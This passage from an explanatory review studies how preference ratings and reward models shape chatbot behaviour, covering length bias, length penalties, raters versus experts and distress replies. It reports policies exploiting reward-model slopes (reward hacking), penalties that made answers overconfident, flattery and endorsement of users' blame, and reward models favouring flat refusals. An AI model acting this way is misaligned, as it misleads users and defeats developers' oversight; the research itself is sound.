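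Other people's opinions are an imperfect measure too, because a model with a high average on one quality usually had a high average on all of them. The result could therefore just mean that everyone liked the better models. Chen and colleagues checked this by pairing each priority with the wrong quality. The average effect fell to −0.06, from 0.93 when they analysed this measure separately with the right pairs. So people who cared about creativity, for instance, seem to have favoured models that others found creative, not just models that were good overall.

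Of the twelve text features, length had the strongest association with ratings, although the survey had no question about it. Among answers to the same prompt, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.6 points higher, after the researchers controlled for the other features and the model that wrote the answer. Relevance to the prompt was associated with 3.7 more points, lists and headings with 1.9 more, and refusals and disclaimers with 2.1 fewer.

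Longer responses also seemed more factual to participants, which makes the formats hard to separate. Someone may sincerely say that factuality matters, rate a long answer highly, and still teach a reward model to prefer length.

We can't determine the best length from this analysis, however, because it assumes that each person's preference changes linearly with the logarithm of word count. Half of the responses had 57 words or fewer, so a reader whose ideal was 150 words would have rewarded extra length almost every time and looked much the same as a reader whose ideal was 600.

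### When people ask for a shorter answer

After each conversation, participants wrote feedback in their own words. A request for a shorter answer is close to a "too long" label, but unprompted. Chen and colleagues used a set of rules to find requests about length or detail. At least 7% of people asked for something shorter, and at least 24% asked for something longer or more detailed.

These requests predicted ratings better than the survey did. People who asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings, and people who asked for longer ones gave it more. Requests from earlier conversations alone showed the same pattern, so participants weren't just describing ratings they had already given. The survey priorities added no detectable information about the weight on length after adjusting for each person's tendency to call everything important.

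But people who asked for shorter answers didn't necessarily rate them higher. Chen and colleagues estimate that someone who asked for a shorter answer in one of five other conversations would give length about 1.2 points less weight than someone who never mentioned it. If the usual weight is 5.6 points, that leaves about 4.4. A reward model trained on this person's ratings would still favour longer answers, while one trained on their written requests would favour shorter ones.

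This has at least two possible explanations. The person may have wanted answers that were longer than most but shorter than the longest, in which case the ratings and the request agree. Or the person may have asked for brevity without valuing it much, like the coffee drinkers who said they wanted a stronger flavour. Just-about-right labels for every response would distinguish these explanations, but PRISM doesn't have them.

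The requests are also incomplete evidence. An independent coder checked a sample and found that about three-quarters of the requests the rules flagged were real, but that the rules missed around four in five of all requests. Requests in a conversation also had no detectable link with the weight on length in that conversation, perhaps partly because the feedback covered the whole conversation while the ratings covered only the opening answers.

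Participants also rated their reasons for choosing their favourite response, and these reasons closely matched their own perceptions. People who found a response unusually creative tended to name creativity as a reason, with a standardised association of 0.55. The association with the text feature for the same quality was only 0.03. But people gave their reasons and perceptions at the same time, so they may have been justifying a choice they had already made. As with the dessert questions, two answers from the same person can agree without either explaining the rating.

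### Can a reward model use these individual differences?

People differed in how much they rewarded length, and these differences seemed fairly stable across conversations. The average weight on length was 0.23 on a standardised scale, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of people would rate shorter answers higher, other things being equal.

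It was almost impossible to tell which people these were. Chen and colleagues divided each person's conversations into two random halves and estimated the weights separately for each half. For a typical feature, the two estimates had a correlation of only 0.02. Simulations showed that a median of six conversations per person would produce a correlation about this low even if the differences are real. The evidence that they are real also depends on the statistical model, because a method with fewer assumptions gave a range of estimates too wide to confirm the differences for length.

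The researchers then tried to predict how people would order responses in conversations left out of training. A model that treated everyone alike got 65.8% of pairs right. They added different kinds of personal information and measured the change:

| Change to the model | Change in accuracy, percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Add written feedback from the person's other conversations | +0.13 | 0.02 to 0.24 |
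| Add the person's taste for particular language models | +0.13 | −0.04 to 0.30 |
| Add survey priorities, combined with text features | −0.23 | −0.45 to 0.00 |
| Add demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 | −0.85 to −0.26 |
| Use a better shared model with no personal information | +1.11 | 0.73 to 1.52 |

A gain of 0.13 points means one more correct prediction in about 770 pairs. The intervals don't account for the researchers having tried twelve sources of information, so even this gain could be luck. Weights learned from a person's own ratings made the predicted ratings slightly more accurate but didn't improve the predicted order. Personal information might therefore be a little more useful for predicting how much a person likes a response than for predicting which of two they prefer.

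Longer histories might help, but two other studies give reasons for caution. Chen and colleagues report that PRISM-X, by Kirk and colleagues, invited 530 PRISM participants back after two years. Training a model further on one person's preferences brought only marginal gains over training on everyone's. In LiteraryTaste, by Chung and colleagues, 60 readers each described their taste in reading and then chose between 100 pairs of creative texts. Their descriptions were of limited use for modelling their choices, so a shortage of choices can't be the whole problem.

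These results concern average accuracy across many kinds of prompt. A developer who only wants to set the length of answers might do better with a direct question about length, which the survey didn't include. Chen and colleagues recommend testing such questions against people's later choices. The PRISM participants also rated short answers from 2023 models, so we can't assume they would reward extra length in newer models' much longer answers.

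### An experiment with all four targets

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, compared more formats than any of these studies, but no people took part. They worked with ten simulated tasks, such as making a robot walk or driving through a roundabout, in which the computer already knew the true reward. From that reward they generated six types of feedback:

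| Type | How the researchers simulated it |
|---|---|
| Rating | Sorted the total reward for a stretch of behaviour into ten levels |
| Comparison | Picked the stretch with the higher total, leaving out near-ties |
| Demonstration | Recorded a well-trained agent |
| Correction | Replaced a stretch of behaviour with a better one from a well-trained agent |
| Description | Gave the average reward for a group of similar situations and actions |
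| Preference between descriptions | Picked the group with the higher average |

When the feedback contained no errors, agents trained on descriptions and on preferences between descriptions generally did best. Exceptions included a swimming task, in which demonstrations worked better. In that task and one other of the ten, learned rewards did significantly worse than the true reward.

The experiment shows that the same information can be easier or harder to learn from depending on its form. It can't show whether people's answers conflict, because every type of feedback was generated from a single reward, with no tastes or attitudes behind it. Descriptions succeeded partly because the simulation averaged the true reward over similar situations, which a person would find very hard to do.

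None of the studies in this section trained reward models on all four targets using the same raters. An experiment that did so could be small if it focused on one attribute, such as length. A developer could take a few hundred everyday questions, including the one about the kettle, and write the answer to each at eight lengths from 50 to 1,000 words. Each rater would respond in all four formats, in random order and on different days. Separate groups would use only one format each, to show whether using one format changes how people respond in another. The developer would then train four reward models, one for each format, and find the length that each scores highest.

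The last step would be to show those answers to new people, as the lemonade and coffee-milk researchers did. A preference test alone would not be enough, because it is one of the four formats. Among the imaginary kettle readers, the 300-word answer would beat the 491-word answer by 60 votes to 40, even though its mean liking is lower. The new people should therefore also rate how much they like each answer without seeing the others, preferably after trying to descale a kettle with it.

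## Why do trained models overshoot, and how can a reward model stop at the right amount?

The PRISM participants mostly rated short answers, so their ratings would give a reward model plenty of evidence that 100 words are better than 50, but very little about whether 1,000 are better than 500. The reward model would still score every length, and the policy would move towards whichever length scored highest.

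### Correct votes, wrong length

Suppose readers would ideally like 350 words on descaling a kettle, but raters only see answers of 100, 200 and 300 words. An answer of x hundred words is worth −0.5(x − 3.5)² to every reader, and raters choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts:

| Comparison | Votes | Score difference |
|---|---|---|
| 200 words against 100 words | 88–12 | 2 |
| 300 words against 200 words | 73–27 | 1 |
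| 300 words against 100 words | 95–5 | 3 |

The longer answer wins every comparison, and the majority is right to prefer it each time. As in the ideal-point model, the longer of two answers wins whenever the midpoint between their lengths is below the ideal length, so longer answers usually win if most training pairs have midpoints below the ideal.

The votes say little about what happens beyond 300 words. A reward model that uses only word count has to fit a straight line, which rises by about 1.45 points per 100 words. Another possible curve rises by half as much with each extra 100 words. It fits the votes as well as the readers' true curve does, but it never turns down. Here are all three, with the 300-word answer set to zero:

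| Words | True curve | Straight line | Halving steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −3.0 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| 200 | −1.0 | −1.5 | −1.0 |
| 300 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 400 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 600 | −3.0 | 4.4 | 0.9 |

All three curves rank the answers that raters saw in the same order, so an accuracy test on similar pairs couldn't reveal the problem, but training the policy would. Suppose the starting model writes 100 words 30% of the time, 200 words 30%, 300 words 20%, 400 words 15% and 600 words 5%. With β = 1, the formula for the best policy gives the 600-word answer a probability of 81% under the straight line and 0.5% under the true curve.

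A reward with word count and its square as features would peak at 350 words, although nobody saw an answer of that length. But a few votes could shift this estimate considerably. If 77 raters instead of 73 had preferred 300 words to 200, the two neighbouring comparisons would put the peak at about 400. A difference of four votes in 100 could easily be due to chance.

### From known problem to recent evidence

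Reward over-optimisation is when training keeps raising a reward model's score after the answers have stopped improving. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 2020 onwards on how optimising an imperfect reward eventually makes the true outcome worse, and studies from 2024 that connect reward models' length bias with wordy policies. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 study in which ordinary reward models scored longer answers higher even when they were no more helpful.

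A policy can closely follow a slope in its reward. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) trained a language model on mathematics problems, using scores from a critic, a network that had learned to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. In the critic's training data, long answers were correct less often. The policy's answers became 35% shorter without a correction for length, but with the full correction they became 34% longer and ran into the length limit. The paper attributes both changes to the policy exploiting the reward, and concludes that a bias is "harmless to read and unsafe to optimize against". This critic learned from mathematics rather than human preferences, but a policy could exploit a leftover slope in a preference reward model in the same way.

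A shortage of long answers in the candidate set can't fully explain length bias. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) trained a standard Bradley–Terry reward model on Skywork, a public collection of preference pairs. The model's scores correlated with length at 0.53, although the paper reports no explicit preference for length in the data. Some of that correlation may be legitimate, since longer answers can contain more useful information. To separate length from quality, researchers need pairs that differ almost only in length.

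### Flattery, fluff and fog

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, built such pairs and used them to test four reward models trained on Skywork. They studied five features, length, structure (such as lists), jargon, flattery and vagueness, with 100 questions for each. GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote its answer to exaggerate one feature, and then rewrote that version to reduce the feature. Comparing the two rewritten versions helps cancel out side effects of rewriting.

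Three people judged each pair. Crowd raters did this for the first four features. The researchers themselves acted as domain experts for vagueness, because many of those questions needed specialist knowledge. The table shows how often the exaggerated version won, and how a correction changed the share of pairs on which the reward models disagreed with most people:

| Feature | Reward models | People | Change in disagreement, percentage points | 95% interval |
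|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 60% | 34% | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Structure | 90% | About the same | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |
| Jargon | 48% | 21% | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Flattery | Slightly below people | About 50% | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Vagueness | 61% | Much lower | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |

The length result is the clearest sign of overshoot, because the reward models usually scored padded responses higher while people usually chose the shorter version. Jargon is a different kind of failure, because it barely changed the reward models' scores even though people disliked it.

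Flattery is harder to interpret. The reward models chose the flattering version about as often as people did, but their choices differed from the majority's on about 41% of pairs, so they often chose flattery where most people didn't. Three language models used as judges chose the flattering version 75–85% of the time. GPT-4o had instructions not to overdo the flattery, so the study doesn't show how people or reward models would react to gushing praise.

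Bharadwaj and colleagues also looked for the source of these biases in 2,500 training pairs. When only one answer was a list, raters chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. A reward model could have exaggerated these moderate tendencies. For length, however, the link with human choices was about the same in the training data as in the experiment, so skewed labels don't obviously explain why reward models score padded answers higher.

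To correct the reward models, the researchers took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and trained the models to score the chosen answer above this new version. The average gap between the reward models' and people's rates fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, and accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed. But the gap shrank by more than chance would easily explain only for jargon and vagueness. Every new pair taught the reward models that more of a feature is worse, so with enough of these pairs, a reward model could learn to prefer answers that are too short or too plain.

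### How much do finished chatbots overshoot?

Borisov and colleagues measured excess length with YapBench, a set of 304 English prompts that need only a very short answer. It has 60 unclear messages such as "help", to which a chatbot need only reply with a brief question, 126 simple factual questions, and 118 requests for one line of code. For each prompt they wrote the shortest answer that was still correct and clear. If that answer has B characters and the chatbot's has L, the score is

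excess = max(0, L − B)

A chatbot's index is the average of its median excess in the three categories. These are four of the ten least wordy models out of 76:

| Model | Index | Unclear messages | Factual questions | One line of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22.7 | 18 | 36 | 14 |
| GPT-4 | 51.2 | 44 | 28 | 81.5 |
| GLM-4.7 | 66.3 | 138.5 | 58.5 | 2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.8 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 |

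GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest of the four models, added the least. When asked for the largest planet in the solar system, it replied only "Jupiter", while the three newer models added diameters or comparisons with Earth. Across the 57 models with known release dates, newer ones were slightly wordier, but the correlation was only 0.21. The tests date from around the end of 2025, so they don't cover the latest models.

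The score measures excess over the shortest sufficient answer, which isn't always the one people like best. Some readers may enjoy an extra fact about Jupiter. The score also doesn't penalize answers that are too short, so a chatbot that said nothing would get zero, the best possible score.

YapBench also doesn't show that reward models caused the excess. *Demystify Verbosity Compensation Behavior of Large Language Models* tested 14 models and found that they were more uncertain when they gave wordy answers. *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* also found unnecessarily long answers in 12 models across five datasets. The excess is therefore well established, but its causes are less clear.

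### The right amount of help

A chatbot can also give too much or too little help with a risky request. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 American crowd raters play users with harmless or malicious purposes and judge 3,840 exchanges. In each exchange, the chatbot refused flatly, refused with a reason, offered a safer topic, complied partially or complied fully. When it complied partially, it gave general information but no usable details, and it did not openly refuse.

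Participants liked full compliance most, even when they were playing someone with a malicious purpose. They liked partial compliance second best, and it lowered ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as a flat refusal did. When Zheng and colleagues had five reward models and a GPT-4o judge score the same five response styles, partial compliance often scored lowest of the four kinds of refusal. Several models scored flat refusals highest when the purpose was malicious.

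The reward models thus often undervalued partial help that users would accept. But user ratings wouldn't make a good replacement target, because they keep rising up to full compliance and leave out possible harm to other people, which is the reason to stop earlier. A developer needs to judge that harm separately, and can then use the ratings to choose among the responses that are safe enough. The study covers only single exchanges, and participants may not have reacted as real users would.

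### Showing raters both sides of the peak

The most direct remedy for the three-answer example is to add longer answers. For an ideal length a, the comparisons should include

some pairs with (x₁ + x₂)/2 < a and others with (x₁ + x₂)/2 > a

where x₁ and x₂ are the two lengths. If raters also saw 400 and 600 words, 300 would tie with 400 and beat 600 by 95 votes to 5. The curve with halving steps predicts that 300 would lose both comparisons, with 38% and 29% of the vote, so the new votes would rule it out.

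Food researchers routinely test levels on both sides of a peak, as in the sugar experiments. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested a related idea with language models by building pairs around one feature. Kim, Oh and Lee also built such pairs in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, to separate content quality from wordiness. Both groups aimed to weaken length bias, which is easier than finding the best length.

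Better sampling can't help a reward that can't form a peak, such as one based on word count alone. The developer also has to cover different kinds of prompts, since answers on both sides of 350 words may all be too short for a tax question. And if the longer answers are also more accurate, raters' choices will still reflect both length and accuracy.

### Removing the effect of length

Another approach leaves the training data alone and corrects the scores. In the simplest version, the developer fits a straight line through the scores and subtracts it:

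r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − g × length of y, where g = covariance of score and length / variance of length

In the three-answer example, the scores of −3, −1 and 0 rise by an average of 1.5 per 100 words. Subtracting this trend gives −4.5, −4.0 and −4.5, so the 200-word answer now scores best. Applying the same correction to the readers' whole curve also moves its peak from 350 words to 200, the middle of the lengths that raters saw. If the lengths were evenly spaced and the curve had this shape, the peak would land there whatever length readers wanted.

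Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, propose a correction that developers can apply after training. The version that Lamparth and colleagues tested uses a flexible curve instead of a line:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − average score of answers of similar length

This leaves all lengths with the same average score. It works if length shouldn't matter, but it also removes any peak at a length people actually prefer. Zhao, Cai and colleagues model the shape of the bias in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*. They argue that earlier methods either assume the bias is linear or don't describe it at all. A more accurate shape helps, but it doesn't show how much of the relationship between length and score reflects what people want.

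Statistical corrections have had mixed results on language models. *Eliminating Inductive Bias* reduced its reward model's correlation with length only from 0.53 to 0.47. Lamparth and colleagues applied the flexible correction to five reward models and used each to pick the best of several answers to a prompt. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the average size of the correlation fell from 0.32 to 0.04 when they pooled all prompts. But among answers to the same prompt, four of the five corrected models favoured shorter ones, and three of those four had a stronger length bias than before. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all five favoured longer answers. The policy chooses among answers to one prompt, so the correlations within a prompt matter more than the pooled one.

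### Why a blanket penalty moves the error

A developer can also subtract a fixed amount for every word or token:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ × length of y

Suppose readers want 200 words about kettles and 800 about inheritance tax. The reward model overshoots by 200 words on kettles, where it has learned an unwanted slope, and is right about tax. If both curves bend as in the earlier example, each point of penalty per 100 words moves both peaks down by 100 words:

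| Penalty per 100 words | Best kettle answer | Best tax answer | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 800 | 200 |
| 1 | 300 | 700 | 200 |
| 2 | 200 | 600 | 200 |

The penalty fixes the kettle answer but makes the tax answer worse. No value of λ fixes both, because the two prompts need different corrections. A uniform penalty would work only if the reward model overshot by the same amount on every prompt, and the YapBench results make that doubtful. GPT-5.2's median excess was 190 characters on unclear messages but 21 on requests for code.

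The error can also move to another attribute. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens, four times each:

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open factual questions | 56% | 41% |
| Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |

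With the length penalty, the policy gave shorter answers that expressed more confidence and were correct less often. Without the penalty, accuracy and confidence stayed where they had been before training, so the penalty seems to have caused the change. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. One likely reason is that qualifications take up words, so shortening answers removes them.

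Flattery is another possible substitute, although they found no reliable change in it in that experiment. Eight models gave 14,375 answers to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after adjustment for the model and the prompt. A length penalty could therefore accidentally reward agreement.

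In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) reject the assumption that longer is always better and adapt the length correction instead of applying it uniformly. They report less wordiness and better overall quality. This is closer to what the kettle and tax prompts need, although any adaptive method still has to determine when a long answer is justified.

### A separate score for each attribute

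Instead of correcting a single overall score, a developer can train several and add them:

R(x, y) = Σ αₖ rₖ(x, y)

where rₖ is the score for attribute k and αₖ its weight. Researchers have tested this on language models. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *AMoPO*, combine helpfulness, correctness and instruction following, and adjust the weights during training. They use the policy's own word probabilities in place of separate reward models, and report better results than competing methods. A weighted sum suits these three attributes because people nearly always want more of each. If rₖ is simply the amount of warmth or text, the sum again pushes the policy to one end.

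For such attributes, the developer can use just-about-right labels:

r(x, y) = q(x, y) − Σ (uⱼ × P(too much of j) + vⱼ × P(too little of j))

q covers the attributes that should keep rising, and the model learns to predict both probabilities from the labels. The weights are the drops in liking from the penalty analysis, u = 1.5 for too long and v = 1.2 for too short. An answer with a 20% chance of being too long and a 10% chance of being too short therefore loses 1.5 × 0.20 + 1.2 × 0.10 = 0.42 points.

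This remedy adapts a method from food research. The closest evidence from language models comes from Kamoda and colleagues, whose distance penalty predicted people's ratings of existing answers well. That result supports the form of the reward, but predicting ratings is an easier test than training a policy.

The formula's penalty stops growing once everyone agrees that an answer is too long. A 2,000-word answer and a 5,000-word answer both lose 1.5 points, so if q still rises slightly with length, the policy scores higher by writing the longer one. The penalty also can't prevent overshoot in attributes that nobody labelled. In Lamparth and colleagues' experiment, labels for length alone wouldn't have revealed the misplaced confidence.

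### An ideal that depends on the prompt

A penalty on the distance from an ideal keeps growing as the answer gets longer:

r(x, y) = q(x, y) − w × (length of y − a(x))²

The function a(x) predicts the best length for prompt x, perhaps from the ideal lengths that raters state after reading an answer. It could return 200 for the kettle question and 800 for the inheritance tax question, which would solve the problem shown in the blanket-penalty table. The same formula covers warmth and formality if a term is added for each.

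The rest of the reward can still pull the policy away from the ideal. If q rises by k points per 100 words, and we measure length in hundreds of words, the optimum is

a(x) + k/(2w)

With k = 2 and w = 0.5, the answer is 200 words too long. Raising w to 2 cuts the error to 50 words. A larger w makes the policy follow the predicted ideal more closely, which helps only if the prediction is accurate.

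Stated ideals come from consumer research, where the skin cream that best matched them did well, but not clearly better than an existing cream. PAL tested learned, prompt-dependent ideals on language models and found little benefit when the choices came from real people. Neither result shows whether a policy trained with a(x) would write answers of the right length.

Predicting a(x) is difficult, partly because it can depend on the user as well as the question. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave six reward models and language-model judges a user's values and preferences for wordiness, reading difficulty, confidence and warmth. Given the full profile, even the best model chose the response that fitted the user less than 75% of the time. Given only the relevant preferences, accuracy exceeded 99%, but the researchers had kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 judged perfectly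 under that condition, so that figure is inflated. All the users and responses were synthetic. Still, the gap suggests that developers should give the reward model a short statement such as "wants brief answers" instead of everything known about the user.

### Checking where the policy ended up

Lamparth and colleagues proved that even a better test set can't show how a correction will change the policy. They constructed cases with the same reward model, correction and test data but different starting models. In one case the correction worked, in another it worked but created a new bias, and in the others it made no overall improvement or did harm. No score computed from the test data could be used to distinguish the cases, even if the data included the true value of every answer.

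To see the difference, developers have to compare what the policy writes before and after the correction, and measure other attributes besides the one they meant to fix. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods and found that none had enough reported evidence to make this distinction. They recommend trying a correction with at least two starting models and reporting changes in length, confidence and flattery alongside correctness.

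When the best amount lies between the extremes, the policy's own answers are also the best source of new training data. A developer can ask new raters how much they like those answers and whether each is too long, about right or too short. If the policy has drifted to 600 words, its answers include lengths that were missing from the original comparisons, and the next reward model can learn that ratings start to fall before 600 words.

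## How do crowd raters and expert panels differ, and which should answer which question?

Suppose a chatbot explains how to descale a kettle with vinegar, then suggests adding some bleach to get rid of the smell. A user may like the answer because it is short and friendly. Someone trained to measure warmth may give it 7 out of 10. A chemist will object that mixing vinegar and bleach releases chlorine gas. All three can be right because they are answering different questions.

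Users report what they like, though developers often pay crowd raters to answer in their place. A trained panel measures how much of each attribute a response has. Domain experts judge whether the response is correct and what could happen to someone who follows it. Developers sometimes give all three jobs to the same people, as NVIDIA did when HelpSteer2's raters scored helpfulness, verbosity and correctness. Food researchers traditionally use different people to measure a food's attributes and to report how much they like it.

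### Why food researchers separate measuring from liking

Members of an expert panel are trained to use a scale the same way. In *Validation of Optimization Methods for Sensory Characteristics Using Rate-All-That-Apply and Intensity Scales*, Jeong, Kwak and colleagues (2024) trained eight people for 16 hours over three months before having them rate apple juice. The panel agreed on 12 attributes and tied the scale to reference samples. For sweetness, a 2% sugar solution was a 2 and a 7% solution was a 7. For chatbots, the equivalent would be a set of sample answers with agreed warmth scores.

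Training people for a tasting panel makes them less like ordinary consumers, and eight people can't represent everyone who buys juice anyway. Consumers know whether they like a juice but may not be able to separate the attributes that make them like it.

Preference mapping combines the two kinds of data. Jeong and colleagues used a version with five steps:

1. The panel rates the intensity of every attribute in every product.
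2. Researchers condense those ratings into a map on which similar products lie close together.
3. Consumers rate how much they like each product, and researchers fit a surface that predicts each consumer's liking at every point on the map.
4. For each consumer, they mark the area where predicted liking is above the average for all consumers.
5. They overlay these areas. The point that falls inside the most areas is the ideal product.

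On a map with coordinates u and v, one consumer's surface might be

liking = b₀ + b₁u + b₂v + b₃u² + b₄v² + b₅uv

As in the ideal-point model, the squared terms allow a peak in the middle. The ideal product in step 5 is the one that the most people are predicted to like more than average, so it resembles the acceptability optimum of a threshold reward model.

A developer could build a reward model on the same principle:

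r(x, y) = h(m₁(x, y), …, m_k(x, y))

Each m predicts the panel's measurement of one attribute, and h predicts users' liking from those measurements. If users' tastes change, the developer only has to collect new liking ratings and refit h. But h can't reward anything the panel didn't measure. Kamoda and colleagues' formula for chatbot answers has a similar structure, but their crowdworkers supplied both the attribute ratings and the acceptability scores.

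### Can consumers replace the panel?

A trained panel is slow and expensive, so Jeong and colleagues tested whether consumers could do its job. They had 160 people taste seven commercial juices and say how much they liked each one. Half of these people then rated all 12 attributes on a line from low to high. The other half picked the attributes that applied and rated only those, from 1 to 5. The researchers drew one map from the panel's measurements and one from each group of consumers, using the same 160 people's liking scores for all three. They then blended the commercial juices to match each map's ideal and gave the blends to 80 new people:

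| Source of the attribute ratings | Ideal blend | Mean liking, 1 to 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained panel | 54% juice 3, 36% juice 1, 9% juice 2 | 6.3 |
| Consumers, attributes that applied | 76% juice 1, 17% juice 7, 7% juice 3 | 6.2 |
| Consumers, all attributes | 51% juice 1, 46% juice 3, 3% juice 2 | 6.7 |
| None (juice 1 as sold) | 100% juice 1 | 6.2 |

The recipes differed, but the differences in liking weren't statistically significant. Jeong and colleagues conclude that consumers can replace the panel for this purpose. The panel's training brought no visible gain, but none of the blends was liked significantly more than juice 1 either, so the experiment is a weak test of which map is best. Liking also varied between groups of tasters. Juice 6 was one of the favourites in the first test, but the new tasters gave it only 4.9.

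The panel and the consumers didn't always perceive the same thing. Juice 7 was pure apple juice, while juice 1 contained about 10% juice plus sweeteners and flavouring. The panel gave them 8.6 and 3.1 out of 15 for apple flavour, but the consumers who rated only the attributes that applied gave them 2.5 and 2.8 out of 5. Those consumers may have confused sweetness with apple flavour, or expected apple juice to taste like the sweetened kind. A manufacturer needs the panel's figures to compare recipes against a fixed standard, and the consumers' figures to advertise a juice as full of apple flavour. Crowd raters who call a chatbot's answer "technical" may also mean something different from a panel that has agreed on a definition.

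### Crowdworkers and experts on the same comparisons

For language models, MultiPref allows a direct comparison between crowdworkers and experts. It contains 10,461 pairs of responses from six models. Two crowdworkers and two screened domain experts judged each pair on a five-point scale. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, examines how often the two groups disagree.

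The experts often disagreed with each other. On 50.1% of the pairs, the two experts gave different verdicts, so any "expert majority" would depend on a rule for breaking ties. Jha therefore concentrates on the 2,885 pairs for which both crowdworkers agreed and both experts agreed. The preprint makes a similar comparison with MT-Bench, a benchmark for chatbots, where the two groups were the benchmark's authors and experts they had recruited:

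| Result | MultiPref, crowd and experts | MT-Bench, authors and experts |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs on which each group agreed internally | 2,885 | 246 |
| Groups gave different labels | 23.6% | 30.5% |
| Groups chose opposite winners | 9.2% | 8.5% |
| Models that changed place in the ranking | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

When the labels differed but the winners weren't opposite, one group saw a tie and the other didn't.

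Some of these reversals would probably happen even if crowdworkers and experts had identical tastes. Suppose every rater picks the better of two responses 80% of the time. Two raters will then agree on the better response 64% of the time and on the worse one 4% of the time. If two such pairs of raters each agree internally, the chance that they chose opposite winners is

2 × 0.64 × 0.04 / (0.64 + 0.04)² ≈ 11%

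This is more than the 9.2% in MultiPref, so the reversals alone don't prove that experts apply different standards. A fair test would compare the 9.2% with the reversal rate between two pairs of raters from the same group, but MultiPref has only one pair from each group for every comparison.

Jha also had three open-weight language models judge a sample of 2,500 comparisons. Among the pairs on which a judge gave a consistent verdict, it agreed with the crowd more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points depending on the model. Jha withdrew the explanation that noise in the experts' labels caused this gap, because the most consistent judge should then have shown the largest gap but showed the smallest. The models may favor the crowd's choices because developers trained them mainly on crowd preferences, but Jha couldn't check this. The judges were also unreliable, since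 swapping the order of the two responses reversed their choice in 24% to 45% of cases. Still, a developer who reports that an AI judge "agrees with humans" should specify whether those humans were crowd raters or experts.

### Why a stable ranking doesn't make the labels safe

It is tempting to conclude from the unchanged rankings that the choice of raters doesn't matter. Jha shows that the MultiPref result depended partly on how far apart the six models were. Switching from experts to crowdworkers changed a model's win rate by anything from −2.1 to +2.8 percentage points. Two of the models were only 0.8 points apart and had a 38% chance of changing places. Jha estimates the chance that at least one model would move in a ranking of a given size:

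| Models in the ranking | Chance that at least one moves |
|---|---|
| 6 | 28% |
| 10 | 86% |
| 20 | Over 99.9% |

The figures for larger rankings assume that the models' win rates are evenly spaced and that switching raters would affect them about as much as it affected the original six.

Even when crowd raters and experts rank chatbots the same way, their labels can teach a reward model different things. Suppose chatbots P and Q answer the same 100 questions. P's answer is longer but less accurate on 50 of them, and Q's is longer but less accurate on the other 50. If crowd raters always choose the longer answer and experts always choose the more accurate one, both groups rank the chatbots as tied, with 50 wins each, but disagree on every comparison. A reward model would learn to reward length from the crowd's labels and accuracy from the experts' labels.

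Jha conjectures that reward models inherit the disagreement between groups of raters but doesn't train any to test this. The effect probably depends on what the disputed pairs have in common. If the groups differed at random on 9.2% of pairs, a vote of 88 to 12 would become about 81 to 19. The Bradley–Terry difference in score would shrink from 1.99 to 1.45, but the same answer would win. If the groups disagree mostly on pairs in which one answer is longer, the length that the reward model scores highest can change. Developers should therefore count how often the groups disagree and also compare the attributes of the answers each group chose.

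### What users may not notice

Experts have the clearest advantage when a response contains something that users don't notice. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna reply to nearly 3,000 Reddit posts by people in distress who were venting or asking for advice. It wrote three replies to each post, one with no special instructions, one as a close friend and one as a therapist.

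The researchers measured three kinds of behaviour: soothing (comfort and reassurance), reframing (offering another way to see the situation), and endorsing (agreeing with the user's account of what went wrong or who is to blame, or making the emotion more intense). Both personas soothed more than the default, but the friend endorsed more and reframed less, while the therapist did the opposite.

Two raters from a university counselling programme then coded 60 of the replies. Separately, 94 crowd raters each read one post with its three replies, looked for the same behaviours and said how helpful each reply was. The table counts a behaviour as present if both trained raters saw it:

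| Behaviour | Present cases that most crowd raters detected | Agreement between the two trained raters |
|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 86% | 0.80 |
| Reframing | 67% | 0.69 |
| Endorsing | 60% | 0.40 |

The last column shows agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect. Crowd raters seldom reported endorsement that wasn't there. In 86% of the cases where both trained raters said it was absent, most crowd raters agreed.

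The crowd rated the personas almost equally helpful. On a scale from 0 to 4, the default replies averaged 2.73, the friend's 2.87 and the therapist's 2.78. These ratings would give a reward model little basis for favouring either persona, although the friend was more likely to tell an angry user that everyone else was at fault.

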